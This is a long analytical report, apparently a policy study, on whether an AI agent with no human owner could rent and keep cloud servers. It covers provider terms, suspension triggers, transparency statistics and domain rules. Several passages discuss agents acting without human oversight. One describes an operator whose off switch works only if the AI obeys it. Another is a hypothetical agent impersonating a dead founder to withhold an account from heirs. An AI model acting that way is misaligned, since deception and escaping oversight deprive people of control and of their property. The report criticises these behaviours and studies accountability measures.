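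Cloudflare states that humans "must accept Cloudflare's terms of service", but Stripe's tool has a setting that accepts providers' terms "without prompting", so it is less clear how much a human has to do in practice. The user may have consented only by authorising the agent earlier, before anyone knew which host it would choose. The sign-in is a firmer requirement, because Stripe instructs agents to stop when the sign-in page opens, ask the user to complete it, and run nothing further until the user confirms.

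### Who the customer is

Cloudflare's publicity is inconsistent about whether the customer is the agent or its user. Cloudflare announced in a blog teaser that agents "can now be Cloudflare customers", but the full post describes them as acting on behalf of their users. The chief executive of the hosting company Vercel says on the website for Stripe Projects, the service that runs the protocol, that the customer is "increasingly the agent, not just the human behind it". The contract is with the human, though the agent may increasingly be the one choosing the product.

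Under Stripe's developer terms of 18 March (Stripe, 2026), the user is "the Provider's customer". Users must be adults who can make a binding contract. They acknowledge that their agent is an electronic agent under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and that its transactions bind them, even if it exceeded its authority or hallucinated, except where Stripe's own technical errors are involved. A court would therefore have much less to decide than if an agent had signed up with AWS unprompted, because a named person has agreed in advance to be responsible for whatever the agent buys.

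In the self-registered case, the translation agent can't start using Stripe Projects because it has nobody to sign in. The company-held case is also harder here than at AWS, because Stripe's terms are with "the individual using Stripe Projects". A company with no humans has no such individual, even if it could validly hold an AWS account.

The orphaned agent might get much further. Suppose the founder signed in, added a card, raised the limit and then died. Stripe keeps a host's account linked until the user removes the link, so the agent could keep ordering services in the founder's name. Stripe's terms make users "solely responsible for terminating" an agent's authority, which a dead user can't do. They also require users to keep their details up to date, and let Stripe verify a user's identity or end access for any reason. Stripe could use either power against the agent, but the terms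 don't commit it to checking periodically that the user is still alive.

### An account that lasts an hour

In June 2026, Cloudflare went further and let agents put a website online without logging in. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, presents this as a solution to the "wall built for humans" that agents hit when they try to sign up. Cloudflare gives the agent a working account and a link to pass to a person. According to Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, that person has 60 minutes to sign in and claim the account. If nobody does, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it.

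An ownerless agent can use a temporary account, but not to run a business. The translation service would lose its website and customer records after an hour. It also wouldn't fit, because the account's database holds at most 100 megabytes, and a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes even when heavily compressed.

Hosts offer temporary accounts for commercial reasons. Chatterjee and his co-authors expect agents that work in the background, with no human present, to become the norm, and they warn that an agent stuck at a login page "may choose to deploy elsewhere". Hosts that compete for this business will probably keep reducing the number of steps that require a human. They have less reason to stop requiring a customer, because someone has to be responsible for paying them.

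### What AWS offers

AWS has moved in the same direction more cautiously. *Compare sign-up options* describes a new way to open an account, available to a limited number of customers in August 2026. It includes an optional spending limit and a script that connects the customer's own agent to the account. The customer still signs up first, with an existing login.

AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced a trial version of a payment service for agents on 7 May. A developer connects a cryptocurrency wallet and sets a spending limit for each session. When the agent requests something that costs money, the seller's server replies with the standard web code 402, "payment required". AWS's software then pays in stablecoins and returns proof of payment. The news site Verdict reports that the service is mostly for payments under a dollar, and that users must explicitly authorise an agent to use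 a wallet.

With this service, the translation agent could buy a specialist dictionary or hire another agent to check its Finnish. But AWS has automated only the spending, not holding an account, so the agent would still run inside its developer's AWS account, and the developer would still owe AWS for the server.

### Hosts that take cryptocurrency

Some smaller hosts accept cryptocurrency, so a customer can pay without a card company. AltCloud (2026) takes cryptocurrency deposits as well as cards and usually has a server ready within minutes of payment. Its terms, last updated in May, still allow identity checks for business accounts and certain features, and it may refuse any order and refund the money to the customer's balance.

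Decentralised computing markets, which connect customers with many separate owners of machines, have much the same requirements for customers in their contracts as AWS. CUDO Compute requires users to be at least 18 or "a legally recognized entity able to form binding contracts". OctaSpace's *Terms & Conditions* expressly allow customers to run AI agents on rented machines, but the customer must be an adult capable of making a contract.

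The terms of NodeOps, another decentralised network, require every user to be at least 18 and to have the legal capacity to accept the terms. Software lacks that capacity, so an AI agent doesn't qualify, even though the terms define a "person" to include "legal or non-legal entities of any kind", which could cover a program.

Under these hosts' terms, an agent that has no right to an AWS account has no right to an account with them either. But a host that, unlike AWS, knows only an email address and a wallet is unlikely to notice that its customer has died or never existed, so it may not enforce its account-holder requirement for years. That lack of enforcement doesn't give the agent a valid contract.

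These markets can replace a mainstream provider's server more easily than they can replace everything else the business needs. At CUDO Compute, sellers are responsible for their own hardware, so the translation agent's uptime and its customers' documents would depend on whoever owned the machine. The agent would also need a domain name and a way to collect fees. Most people who want a letter translated expect to pay by card, and accepting cards requires an account with a payment company, which must by law identify its customers. An agent could accept only cryptocurrency, but it would have far fewer customers.

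### Agents that try to support themselves

Sigil Wen's Conway project is the best-known attempt to build agents that pay for their own servers. Its agent template, the Automaton, can rent Linux servers from Conway Cloud, the project's marketplace, without a human creating an account or approving the purchase. The Automaton checks its wallet balance as it works. According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, it spends less when the balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero.

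That is close to the self-registered case, and it works because Conway Cloud was built for such customers. But a person still provides the servers. The project's description reads "No human operator required", yet in the same document Sigil Wen reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud. An Automaton there depends on Wen instead of a company like AWS, and Wen can presumably shut down the servers. To identify the customer, a court would probably look first at whoever launched the Automaton and first funded its wallet, as it would with the programmer who sends an agent out to earn its living.

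There is little evidence that these agents earn enough to survive. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a February interview in which Wen claimed that thousands were already running. He also claimed that they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes as they competed to make money from prediction markets and online software. Neither claim shows that any agent made a profit.

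Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes an AI operator that had $100 and 60 days to make $10,000. Its product was a $39 guide to running a business the same way, and it would have needed 257 sales to reach that target. On its second day it had 24 visitors and still no revenue.

The legal customer is the human owner, who had to handle tasks described on the site as "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". According to the AI's log, its off switch is a file named STOP, which in the cloud works only because the AI chooses to obey it. Its enforced limits are the prepaid card and the narrow permissions on its access keys.

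An agent that writes under the name samiopenlife lasted longer but did little better. Over 79 days it spent $2,370 ($30 a day) and earned $50, about 2% of its costs. Somebody else must have supplied the remaining $2,320, and that person is the most likely customer for whatever services it ran on.

The agent reported that all five of its sources of income failed within 40 days. One platform's access key stopped working, and the agent never learned why. Zenn, a Japanese site for technical writing, suspended it without explanation. Another site's usage limits made posting impractical. One marketplace rejected every bid it made for work, and another never sent it any work. The agent ran out of places to sell its work, and none of the five failures involved renting a server, though this is one agent's report on itself.

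Companies that sell infrastructure for such agents give more optimistic accounts. Autonomys describes a "Funding Agent" that holds its own wallet, with keys that no human can see, and automatically buys more computing time when its credit runs low. But the money comes from users' contributions, so the example shows that an agent can pay a bill, not that it can earn the money. EigenCloud's *From wallet to company* presents Sovra, an AI cartoonist, as proof that "sovereign" agents already exist. But EigenCloud built Sovra, so the company is an obvious candidate for the responsible party.

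### Identities that lead back to a person

Several companies and researchers want every agent to carry a verifiable identity that can be traced to someone accountable for it. Microsoft already sells a version for use inside organisations. *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* requires each agent identity in Microsoft's Entra system to have a sponsor, a human responsible for what the agent may access and how long it lasts. An administrator can't create the identity without naming a sponsor.

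Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* lists automatic transfer of sponsorship as an Entra feature for when a sponsor disappears. This addresses something very like the orphaned case, and it can work because an employer knows when its staff leave and has other people to take over. A founder who worked alone has no colleague to inherit the translation agent. Renting a server also doesn't require Entra, so Entra does nothing about agents that no organisation manages.

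The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which *Law at the Speed of AI* set out in November 2026, would apply much more widely. An independent registry would record each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. The agent would also carry what the paper calls smart legal instruments, which are rules that software can check against the applicable law each time the agent acts. Revoking the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". The paper recommends that organisations admit only registered agents. A host that followed this advice would turn away the ownerless translation service, even if its translations were good.

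The paper argues for a registry because today's technical standards can prove that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the permission. Courts can sometimes work this out afterwards, but slowly and from incomplete evidence. With a registry, a customer who lost money over a mistranslated contract would know whom to sue, and a host that saw strange traffic would know whom to ask. The paper warns that without such infrastructure, unregistered agents that can copy themselves are likely to contribute to broad economic instability.

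An LLC with no members might qualify as the translation agent's anchor, because the registry would require only a legal person, which need not be a human, unless it also asked who was behind the LLC. Microsoft's rule avoids this problem by requiring the sponsor to be a human user.

The phrase "own behalf" in technical standards can also mislead outsiders. A working draft published in August by the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, covers "agents acting on their own behalf", meaning agents that log in with their own credentials instead of a user's. The platform that runs the agent issues those credentials, so an organisation still vouches for the agent.

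One objection is the loss of privacy. Stripe's terms already let it give hosts a user's name, email address, mobile number, billing address and the last four digits of their card, where the agent's purchases require it. Someone whose agent tries a dozen services could leave those details with a dozen companies. A general registry would be more intrusive, since whoever controlled it could find the person behind an agent that published political criticism or asked about an illness. The registry could reduce this danger by confirming to hosts that a responsible person exists and revealing the name only under a court order. People would still have to trust whoever ran it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* lists the registry's governance among its open questions.

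The other objection is that registration would exclude harmless software. An honest agent with no owner would say so and be refused, while a criminal's agent could register under a front company or use hosts that don't require registration. The paper lists participants outside the framework as one of the limits of its design.

There is a middle option between refusing an agent and admitting it fully. WorkOS's *Agent Registration*, a tool for handling sign-ups by agents, lets online services accept anonymous agents with restricted permissions and grant the remaining permissions if a person later claims the agent. WorkOS recommends the anonymous level only for exploring a service, but a host could adapt the idea and let an unclaimed agent stay on a small server, with low limits on outgoing email and a deposit to cover claims against it. The translation agent could probably work within the email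 limit. It would have more trouble providing a large enough deposit, because it saves only about $60 a month on the assumed figures, and one badly translated contract could cost a customer far more than that.

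## What leads a provider to act when nobody has complained?

A cloud provider can suspend or close the translation agent's account even if nobody complains. The most likely cause is probably a failed payment, but a suspicious sign-up, traffic that resembles an attack or a routine request for documents could have the same result. AWS can also end the contract without giving a reason. None of these checks is designed to find customers with nobody in charge, so if an ownerless agent lost its server this way, the cause would probably be something that could also happen to a human customer.

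### What AWS and Google can suspend an account for

Under its customer agreement of 1 June 2026, AWS can suspend an account immediately upon notice if it "reasonably determines" that:

- the customer's use of the service poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else
- the use could harm AWS's systems or other customers
- the use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability
- the use could be fraudulent
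- the customer is in material breach of the agreement
- the customer has not paid
- the customer has stopped operating, for instance because it is a company in dissolution

The word "could" makes several of these grounds broad. AWS only has to show that it had reasonable grounds to think harm might occur. The clause also covers what a customer's users do. If somebody used the translation site to prepare a fraud, AWS could suspend the agent's account even though the agent had done nothing wrong.

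Google can also suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, without first allowing time to fix the problem, according to ConductAtlas. In its instructions for resellers, Google Cloud says its own suspensions for possible breaches of its terms happen "in rare cases", but gives no number.

Google tightened its payment terms on 2 September 2026. ConductAtlas (2026) compared the new wording with a copy saved in June. Google could already suspend a customer who paid late. It may now also suspend one who has not missed a payment, if the customer uses a method such as a bank transfer, where authorisation comes after the payment starts, and Google reasonably determines that there is a risk of non-payment. Google may also end the contract immediately over a material breach that it reasonably considers incurable. Having no legal customer might be such a breach, since an agent can't cure it by behaving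 better.

The same update introduced the term "Customer Malfeasance", which covers bad faith, dishonesty, and attempts to avoid fees or get around usage limits. The term lets Google charge for a whole month on plans priced per user account, but it isn't a ground for suspension. Google doesn't price plain servers per user account.

Another clause in the update, which matters more to the translation agent, lets Google bill more often or require prepaid credits if it decides that a customer poses a risk of dishonesty or non-payment. Prepayment would be much better than suspension for an agent that registered itself under a false name, though an agent with $60 a month to spare could struggle to find the money.

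### Failed payments

AWS bills monthly. If it can't charge the main card, it may try any other payment method on the account, add interest of 1.5% a month and suspend the service. On the assumed bill of $810, the interest would be about $12 a month, which the agent could afford. A month without customers would be much harder for the agent to survive, because saving $810 at $60 a month would take more than 13 months.

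The agent could also have the money but be unable to pay. In the orphaned case, its earnings may go into the founder's bank account and its server bill may be charged to the founder's card. When the bank learns of the death, it may freeze both. If it never learns, the card will still expire, and the bank will mail the replacement to the dead founder's home. A company's card expires too, and its bank may want to hear from a human before issuing another.

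AWS could suspend the agent's account over an unpaid bill without considering who owned the agent, as it would with any other account.

### Suspicious sign-ups

Fraud checks matter most when an account is new. A provider can check whether the name, card, address and internet connection are consistent with each other, and score the account by how closely it resembles earlier fraudulent ones. AWS may respond to a suspicious result by billing the account more often or suspending it.

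The self-registered agent is most at risk of failing such a check, since it may have invented its name and has no billing history. It could fail even with honest intentions, because the provider compares it with past fraudsters who also had invented names. In the orphaned case, the founder passed the check years ago with accurate details. A founder who opened the company's account before leaving would probably have passed too.

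Fraud was the most common reason Hostinger, a web host and domain registrar, acted on its own initiative in the year to 16 February 2025. According to its *Digital Services Act* (2025) report, 4,143 of the 6,875 such actions concerned fraud. The report counts phishing and scams separately, but it doesn't define fraud or distinguish false sign-ups from fraudulent websites.

### Unusual traffic and leaked keys

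AWS promises not to access customers' content except to run its services or comply with the law. It can still see how much computing power a server uses and where its traffic goes. The German host Hetzner also checks traffic without reading messages. According to its *Digital Services Act* page, it monitors data about the packets customers send to detect attempts to scan or overwhelm other networks. It also works with organisations that keep blacklists of internet addresses used for abuse, and contacts customers whose addresses appear on one.

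The translation agent doesn't scan or attack anybody, so its ordinary traffic shouldn't lead a provider to act. It could have trouble with a blacklist if it inherited an internet address from a spammer or sent enough unsolicited offers to count as a spammer itself. A provider that judged by usage alone might also mistake it for a cryptocurrency miner, because running a language model all day keeps a server busy for long periods, as mining does.

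A leaked access key could get the agent suspended for somebody else's misconduct. Suppose the agent repairs its own software, publishes the code and accidentally includes the key to its AWS account. A stranger could use the key to start dozens of servers for cryptocurrency mining. AWS would hold the agent responsible for the activity on its account, and could suspend the account as a security risk. If AWS found the key before the stranger did, it might have grounds to act before any damage occurred.

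The agent might notice the leak and replace the key, as a careful human would. But within hours the stranger's servers could run up a bill larger than the agent's savings, and the agent would owe it.

### How Google suspended Railway by mistake

In *Incident Report*, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) describe an outage at their employer, Railway, which runs applications for other companies and developers. At about 22:20 UTC on 19 May 2026, an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's main account, along with many others. Railway's website, databases and Google-hosted servers stopped working.

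Railway had more than three million users and spent at least $10 million a year with Google Cloud, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). TechRadar also learned that Google had been responding to a surge in abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining.

Google restored access to the account by 22:29, but the outage lasted about eight hours. Railway's disks, servers and network connections each needed separate recovery. Applications that Railway ran on AWS and on its own machines also became unreachable, because they relied on routing information stored at Google. Railway accepted responsibility for that design.

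The two companies' accounts of the warnings differ. Khanduri and De Arkland report that Google didn't contact individual customers before the suspension, but TechRadar learned that Google had previously warned affected users about suspicious activity. Google may have warned only some customers. Railway wrote its account while Google's internal review was still pending, so the exact cause of the mistake remains unclear.

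The case shows that an automated check can cut off a legitimate customer with a long payment history. The translation agent would be in a much weaker position after such a mistake. Railway's staff began investigating within minutes and contacted their account manager at Google. The agent has no staff, and if it runs only on the suspended server, the suspension shuts it down too, so it can't file a support request.

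### Sanctions lists and routine checks

AWS's sanctions clause also covers the customer's financial institutions, so a customer can breach it without doing anything if a government adds its bank to a sanctions list. A provider that screens names may also block an innocent customer whose name resembles a listed one. A living founder could clear this up with a passport. A self-registered agent that had invented an ordinary-sounding name might also match someone on the list, and it would have no passport to show.

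A change in tax law could also lead AWS to ask existing customers for more details. The agent could use its own records to answer a question about its income, but it would struggle to say where the customer lives.

Some hosts check identities again during the contract. Worldstream (2026), a Dutch company that rents out servers, verifies individuals' official identity documents and companies' registration details. Where required, it also asks who ultimately owns and controls a company. It may reassess a customer periodically, or after events such as a big change in ordering patterns, an abuse report or an order from an authority.

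Worldstream would have little reason to run an extra check on a translation agent that rented the same server every month, but it might run one if the agent used its profits to rent ten more. The orphaned agent could perhaps supply an old copy of the founder's passport, but using that copy to pass as the founder would be deceptive. The company in the company-held case could supply its registration papers but would have no human owner to name.

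### Orders from authorities

Police or a tax office might contact the host even if the translation business has done nothing wrong, for example to trace a fraudster who used the site or to find out who should file the business's tax return. AWS may end the contract immediately to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities", which needn't be binding orders. However, it will disclose a customer's content only if the law or a binding order requires it.

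Authorities often want information rather than a shutdown. Worldstream received 175 orders for information in 2025 and none to act against illegal content. Akamai (2026), which delivers and hosts online content, received 49 orders from European authorities in the first half of 2025, all for information. A host can answer such an order without closing the account, but somebody has to look up the customer, and an investigator who goes to the address on file may discover that the founder is dead.

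### Ending the contract for any reason

AWS doesn't need any of these triggers to remove the agent. Its agreement lets it end the contract "for any reason" with at least 30 days' advance notice. An AWS employee who learned that the founder had died could close the account this way without working out whether the estate had inherited it.

AWS would keep this power even if the agent had paid its bills for ten years, because under the agreement AWS does not waive a term by failing to enforce it. AWS can also end the contract immediately, regardless of the customer's conduct, if a supplier of technology behind its services withdraws or forces AWS to change them.

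Customers accept such terms partly because they can leave too. An AWS customer may close the account for any reason, without the 30 days' notice AWS must give. The clause may force a human business to move to another host at short notice. The translation agent could move only if another host would accept it, which is harder to arrange when there is no person to sign up for the account.

### What European law adds

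The European Union's *Digital Services Act* requires a host to give the customer reasons when it restricts a service or closes an account because the customer's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms. The reasons must be clear and specific, and the host must also tell the customer whether it used automated means to reach the decision and how to challenge it. Hosts must enforce their restrictions on customers' information diligently, objectively and proportionately.

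If AWS suspended the agent for storing a phishing message that a customer had submitted for translation, it would have to explain its decision. That duty probably wouldn't apply if AWS suspended the agent for an unpaid bill or ended the contract because the founder had died, since neither reason concerns the information on the server. It probably wouldn't apply to a termination on 30 days' notice either, unless AWS was really acting because of something it had found on the server.

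The Act gives its strongest rights of appeal to users of online platforms, which publish their users' material to the public. Platforms must generally provide an internal complaints system and cooperate with independent dispute bodies. A company that only rents out servers has no such duties. Worldstream still lets customers contest its decisions, but in 2025 it didn't systematically count their complaints or the results.

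Platforms reported reversing 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50 million abusive decisions by online platforms*. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

Even the duty to give reasons is difficult to enforce. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), reports that inadequate reasons for restrictions were among the main complaints it received in 2025. Most of the complaints it received were about very large platforms based in Ireland. It opened 26 proceedings of its own that year, focusing on reporting systems, statements of reasons and complaint handling.

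AWS's contract also gives customers in the European Union some protection. It normally excludes liability for lost profits and for services being unavailable, but for these customers the exclusion doesn't cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A mistaken suspension might fall outside the exclusion if AWS had been reckless enough, though somebody would have to bring the claim.

### How often hosts act on their own initiative

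The Digital Services Act also requires many hosts to publish figures on their moderation. The official reporting template counts an action as the provider's own initiative if neither an order from a European authority nor a formal notice of illegal content came first. Maynard explains in *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* that the template separately counts actions that followed detection by "solely automated means".

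Maynard's *OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)* transcribes the French host's figures on notices and orders received, but the company's report doesn't cover removals. The table compares OVHcloud with three other providers. Akamai's number of notices is the sum of its categories.

| Provider | Period | Notices from outside | Actions on own initiative | Found by automated means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
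| Worldstream | 2025 | 8,265 | 0 | 0 |
| Hostinger | 17 February 2024 to 16 February 2025 | 82,291 | 6,875 | 0 |
| Akamai | January to June 2025 | 13,973 | None | None |
| OVHcloud | 17 February to 31 December 2024 | 923,765 | Not reported | Not reported |

Three providers reported on whether they had acted without a complaint. Two had not, and the third attributed none of its actions to automated detection. This suggests that hosts mostly wait for somebody to complain. Worldstream acted on about a fifth of the notices it received, and based 1,641 of those actions on illegality and only one on its own terms. Akamai attributed all of its actions to its terms. The difference may partly reflect how each company labels its decisions. Worldstream's notices also alleged illegal content, so its figures are weak evidence that breaking a contract rarely matters by itself.

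These figures cover content moderation, so a host need not include customers it cut off for unpaid bills, failed identity checks or sanctions, all of which could affect the translation agent. Worldstream may therefore have suspended customers without a complaint, even though its figure is zero. The figures also don't show how many customers each host has, so we can't calculate a customer's chance of losing an account.

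Action that a company counts as its "own initiative" can also follow a complaint. Maynard points out that a user's report about a breach of the company's terms may fall outside the Act's system for notices of illegal content. The company could then count its response as its own initiative.

Providers also describe automation inconsistently. Hostinger attributes its 6,875 actions to "monitoring systems" but lists every one as detected without automation. Advanced Hosting, another infrastructure provider, states in its *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) that it depends on outside reports to detect misuse, but also that it uses algorithms to flag content for human review. If a system raises an alert that a person has to confirm, companies may disagree about whether to call that automated detection.

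AWS published its report for 2025 on 26 February 2026, but the announcement page, *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), gives no totals. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers consumer services such as Search and YouTube, not Google Cloud. In the second half of 2025, Google Shopping alone reported about 2.2 billion actions on its own initiative, 88% of them after solely automated detection, according to Maynard. A shopping service checks product listings that it displays itself, so these numbers are little evidence of how closely Google watches rented servers.

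### Why a provider might never look

A provider has little commercial reason to investigate a customer who pays and causes no trouble. On the assumed figures, the translation agent pays about $9,700 a year in fees. An investigation would take staff time, and if it showed that the agent had no owner, the provider would lose a reliable customer.

European law gives hosts little reason to look either. A host isn't liable for illegal material that a customer stores as long as it doesn't know about the material, or acts quickly once it does. The legal scholar van de Kerkhof observes in *To Host or Not to Host* that hosts seem to have a widening exemption from liability even though their moderation has become more sophisticated. Worldstream follows a principle of "service neutrality" and doesn't generally monitor what customers do. Discovering that an agent has no owner wouldn't by itself oblige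 a host to remove anything, because the lack of an owner doesn't make the agent illegal material.

A provider might still want to know whether an agent has a human owner, because an agent that behaves well today could start sending spam next year, and without an owner there would be nobody to call. The provider could email every customer once a year to ask for confirmation that a person is still in charge. But an agent that answers complaints could probably answer that email too, and some human customers would overlook it. Unless the provider also asked for proof of identity, it might suspend more neglected human accounts than ownerless agents.

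## What happens to an account whose holder never replies?

An account holder who never replies can keep a cloud server for years, because AWS and Google rarely require customers to answer anything. Not replying becomes a problem when a message has a deadline. Google can suspend a customer who doesn't correct a policy violation within 24 hours, even if nobody has read the email about it. An agent that can read its account's mail can meet many of these deadlines itself, until the provider asks for something only a person can supply.

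### Notice that nobody reads

Under its customer agreement of 1 June 2026, AWS can give notice by posting on its website or by emailing the address on the account. An email takes effect when AWS sends it, "whether or not you actually receive the email". A version of Google Cloud's terms from before Google merged them with its Workspace terms has much the same rule. Both companies make the customer responsible for keeping the address current. If the founder of the translation service dies in May, a notice that AWS emails in June is still valid, even though nobody opens the inbox.

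This rule is harsh on a customer who has died, but a provider could hardly work with any other. If notice required proof that someone had read it, customers could block a termination by ignoring their email.

Customers, by contrast, must send formal notices to AWS by hand, fax, courier, or registered or certified mail. An email would not count, but the agent could pay an online service to print and mail a letter.

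Most messages from a host need no answer. New terms take effect without one, since continued use counts as consent. But an unread announcement can still end the agent's business. AWS can raise its prices on 30 days' notice, and on the assumed figures an increase of about 7.5% would use up the agent's whole margin of $60 a month. AWS can also withdraw an important feature on 12 months' notice. An agent that relied on that feature and never saw the warning would stop working without having been suspended or accused of anything.

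Google has a rule on inactive customers, but it doesn't apply to an agent that pays. Under the older terms, Google Cloud could stop serving a project (the container for a customer's servers and data) on 30 days' notice if, for 60 days, the project had incurred no fees and either nobody had opened the administration console or the project had had no network activity. ConductAtlas (2026), which compares the June and September versions, shows that the terms still contain a clause on inactivity. Perhaps nobody has opened the console since the translation agent's founder died, but the project incurs fees every day.

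### When a message needs an answer

If Google learns that a customer is violating its acceptable-use policy, it asks the customer to correct the violation and may suspend the service if the customer doesn't do so within 24 hours. That was the rule on 1 June 2026, and the version of 12 October keeps it, according to ConductAtlas. Google also warns on a help page that it may suspend projects if customers don't respond to notifications "in a timely manner".

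The service terms that AWS (2026) updated on 11 May give customers slightly longer, two business days, to remove content that AWS reasonably believes is illegal or in breach of its terms. After that, AWS may remove the content itself, or suspend the service if it can't. It can act without waiting if the content is illegal or threatens its systems. A customer who materially breaches the customer agreement has 30 days from notice to fix the breach before AWS can terminate, but AWS can suspend the account in the meantime.

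These deadlines require the customer to act, but not to reply. An agent that sees the notice and deletes the offending text in time has done what Google or AWS asked. Google Cloud lets customers name extra contacts for security and suspension notices, so a founder could prepare by adding a mailbox that the agent reads.

Questions are different because only a reply can resolve them. Under its acceptable-use policy, AWS can expect customers to help remedy a violation. Its service terms also require customers to supply information about their content that AWS reasonably requests to check compliance, and to help trace any problem the content may be causing. Neither duty has a fixed deadline or requires customers to answer every email. The duty to supply information covers the customer's content, which doesn't obviously include the customer's identity. AWS could rely on it to ask what the server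 does, but would have a weaker basis for demanding to know whether the founder is still alive.

The agent can still lose its server if nobody answers a small query. The same service terms ban cryptocurrency mining, and a host could mistake the agent's work for mining. Suppose AWS emails the founder to ask what the server is doing. A living founder could answer in two minutes. If nobody answers, AWS can't resolve its suspicion, and the customer may be breaching the duty to supply information. AWS could reasonably suspend the account at that point, even though the agent's work was innocent.

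### From the first email to the deletion of the data

Suppose a customer of the translation service submits a phishing message, and the agent stores the translation on a shareable page. The host finds out and emails the founder, who has died. The agent can't access that inbox and doesn't know anything is wrong.

The table gives the earliest dates on which AWS and Google could act. The Google column combines Google's terms with Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, which describe what happens to a project after a suspension.

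| Time since the email | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The notice takes effect | The notice takes effect |
| 24 hours | Waits for the customer to remove the page | May suspend the service |
| 2 business days | May remove the page, or suspend the service if it can't | Service suspended |
| About 32 days | May end the contract, with no duty to keep the data | Service suspended |
| About 9 months | Data may be long gone | Marks the project for deletion |
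| About 10 months | Data may be long gone | Finishes deleting the project |

The AWS dates assume that AWS suspends the whole account as soon as the two days are up and ends the contract as soon as the problem has gone unfixed for 30 days. AWS could take longer, or a cautious employee might remove only one page, which would leave the agent running. AWS could also act faster, since its customer agreement allows immediate suspension if a customer's use could expose AWS to liability.

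How long AWS keeps the data depends on why it ends the contract. If it does so because a problem was not fixed, it does not have to keep the data for the usual 30 days after termination. If it gives no reason, it must give the customer 30 days' notice and then leave the data in place for another 30 days, about 60 days in all. Even then, somebody has to pay everything owed before retrieving the data.

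Google's nine months help a customer who eventually comes back. The agent can't come back, because it is stored on the suspended server, but an heir might discover the business in time. On AWS, that heir could find the software and customer records gone. If the agent kept the only keys to its cryptocurrency wallet on the server, its savings would be lost too.

Few abandoned accounts are likely to reach the end of this timetable, because a failed payment gives AWS another reason to close most of them. The same could happen to the agent's account, since AWS may charge fees during the suspension, when the agent earns nothing.

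### Account holders who have died or disappeared

The general part of AWS's service terms, which covers all its products, has no procedure for a customer's death. It does make it easier for somebody else to take over an account, because AWS consents in advance to transfers between entities that meet its published requirements. This softens the ban on transfers in the customer agreement, and the service terms prevail where the two conflict. An executor could perhaps use this to transfer the account to an heir's company. But the executor would have to know that the account existed, and in the orphaned case nobody is looking for it.

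Google has a procedure for orphaned projects, though it uses the word more narrowly. Google Cloud treats a project as orphaned if no Google account owns it any longer, for example because every owner's account has been deleted. The founder's death alone would not orphan the project, because the founder's account would still exist. The project would become orphaned if the founder's family, unaware of the translation business, closed that account.

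Google immediately marks most orphaned projects for deletion, but spares some, such as those linked to a billing account or with logged activity by software. The translation agent's project would probably qualify on both grounds. Google tests whether a project is in use or paid for, and a solvent agent with no owner easily passes.

Google uses a stricter definition when somebody asks its support staff for access to a project that doesn't belong to an organisation. Staff can consider the request only if the project has "no active human owners" or none of its registered owners responds. The word "human" matters because software can also hold the owner role on Google Cloud, through a login for programs called a service account. An agent with that role could control every server in the project, and support staff could still treat the project as orphaned. Google doesn't forbid this arrangement,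 and the definition only determines whether somebody else may ask for access.

Before deciding whether to grant access, Google's staff must write to every registered owner at every address on file. They wait at least 72 hours after each attempt, up to a week in total. If an owner refuses, Google can't grant access. If nobody replies, the person requesting access has to prove that the project is theirs, with evidence such as its configuration details, its creation date, or approval from the billing account's administrator. An heir could find this hard, since the founder was probably that administrator and may have left no notes.

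An agent that controlled the founder's mailbox could keep the heir out by replying as the founder and refusing the request. That would be impersonation, and it would turn a harmless service into one that withholds property from its likely owner. An honest agent would have to let the request proceed, or tell Google that the founder had died.

### The domain name may fail before the server

The translation service also needs a domain name, the address that customers type to reach its website. Companies called registrars sell these names under rules from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. AWS and Google may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, but ICANN's rules require a registrar to act. As quoted in staff comments from ICANN (2015), a registrar "shall either terminate or suspend" a registration if its holder goes more than 15 calendar days without answering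 questions about the accuracy of the contact details.

According to a summary that ICANN published for public comment, a registrar must also verify the holder's email address or telephone number within 15 days of a registration, a transfer or a change of details. It must do the same if a message bounces. Verification requires a positive response from the holder, and without one the registrar must verify the details manually or suspend the domain name.

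A domain can therefore stay registered after its founder dies if the founder's mailbox still accepts mail. According to a post on the mailing list of NANOG (2025), a network operators' group, registrars send holders a yearly reminder to check their details, and the 15-day process begins if the reminder bounces. A reminder that reaches an unread inbox doesn't bounce. If the email company later closes the inbox, the next reminder will bounce, and the website could become unreachable two weeks later while its server runs normally and the host notices nothing.

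An agent with access to the mailbox could probably pass the check by following a link. O'Reilly's *The Whois Accuracy Program (WAP)* criticises the process because the holder only has to assert that the details are accurate. An orphaned agent would be making a false assertion if it confirmed the name of somebody it knew to be dead. A self-registered agent that had invented its details would be in a worse position, because the registrar must terminate or suspend a domain name if the holder knowingly supplied false information.

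### How long unattended machines keep running

Companies often keep powering computers that nobody uses, which is some evidence that a machine can keep running after everyone has lost interest in it. In *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'* (2015), Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford, and Jon Taylor of the consultancy Anthesis examined nearly 4,000 servers in company data centres in North America. About 30% were comatose, meaning that they had delivered no information or computing for at least six months and were not new machines waiting for work. If the same share held everywhere, there would have been about 10 million such servers worldwide.

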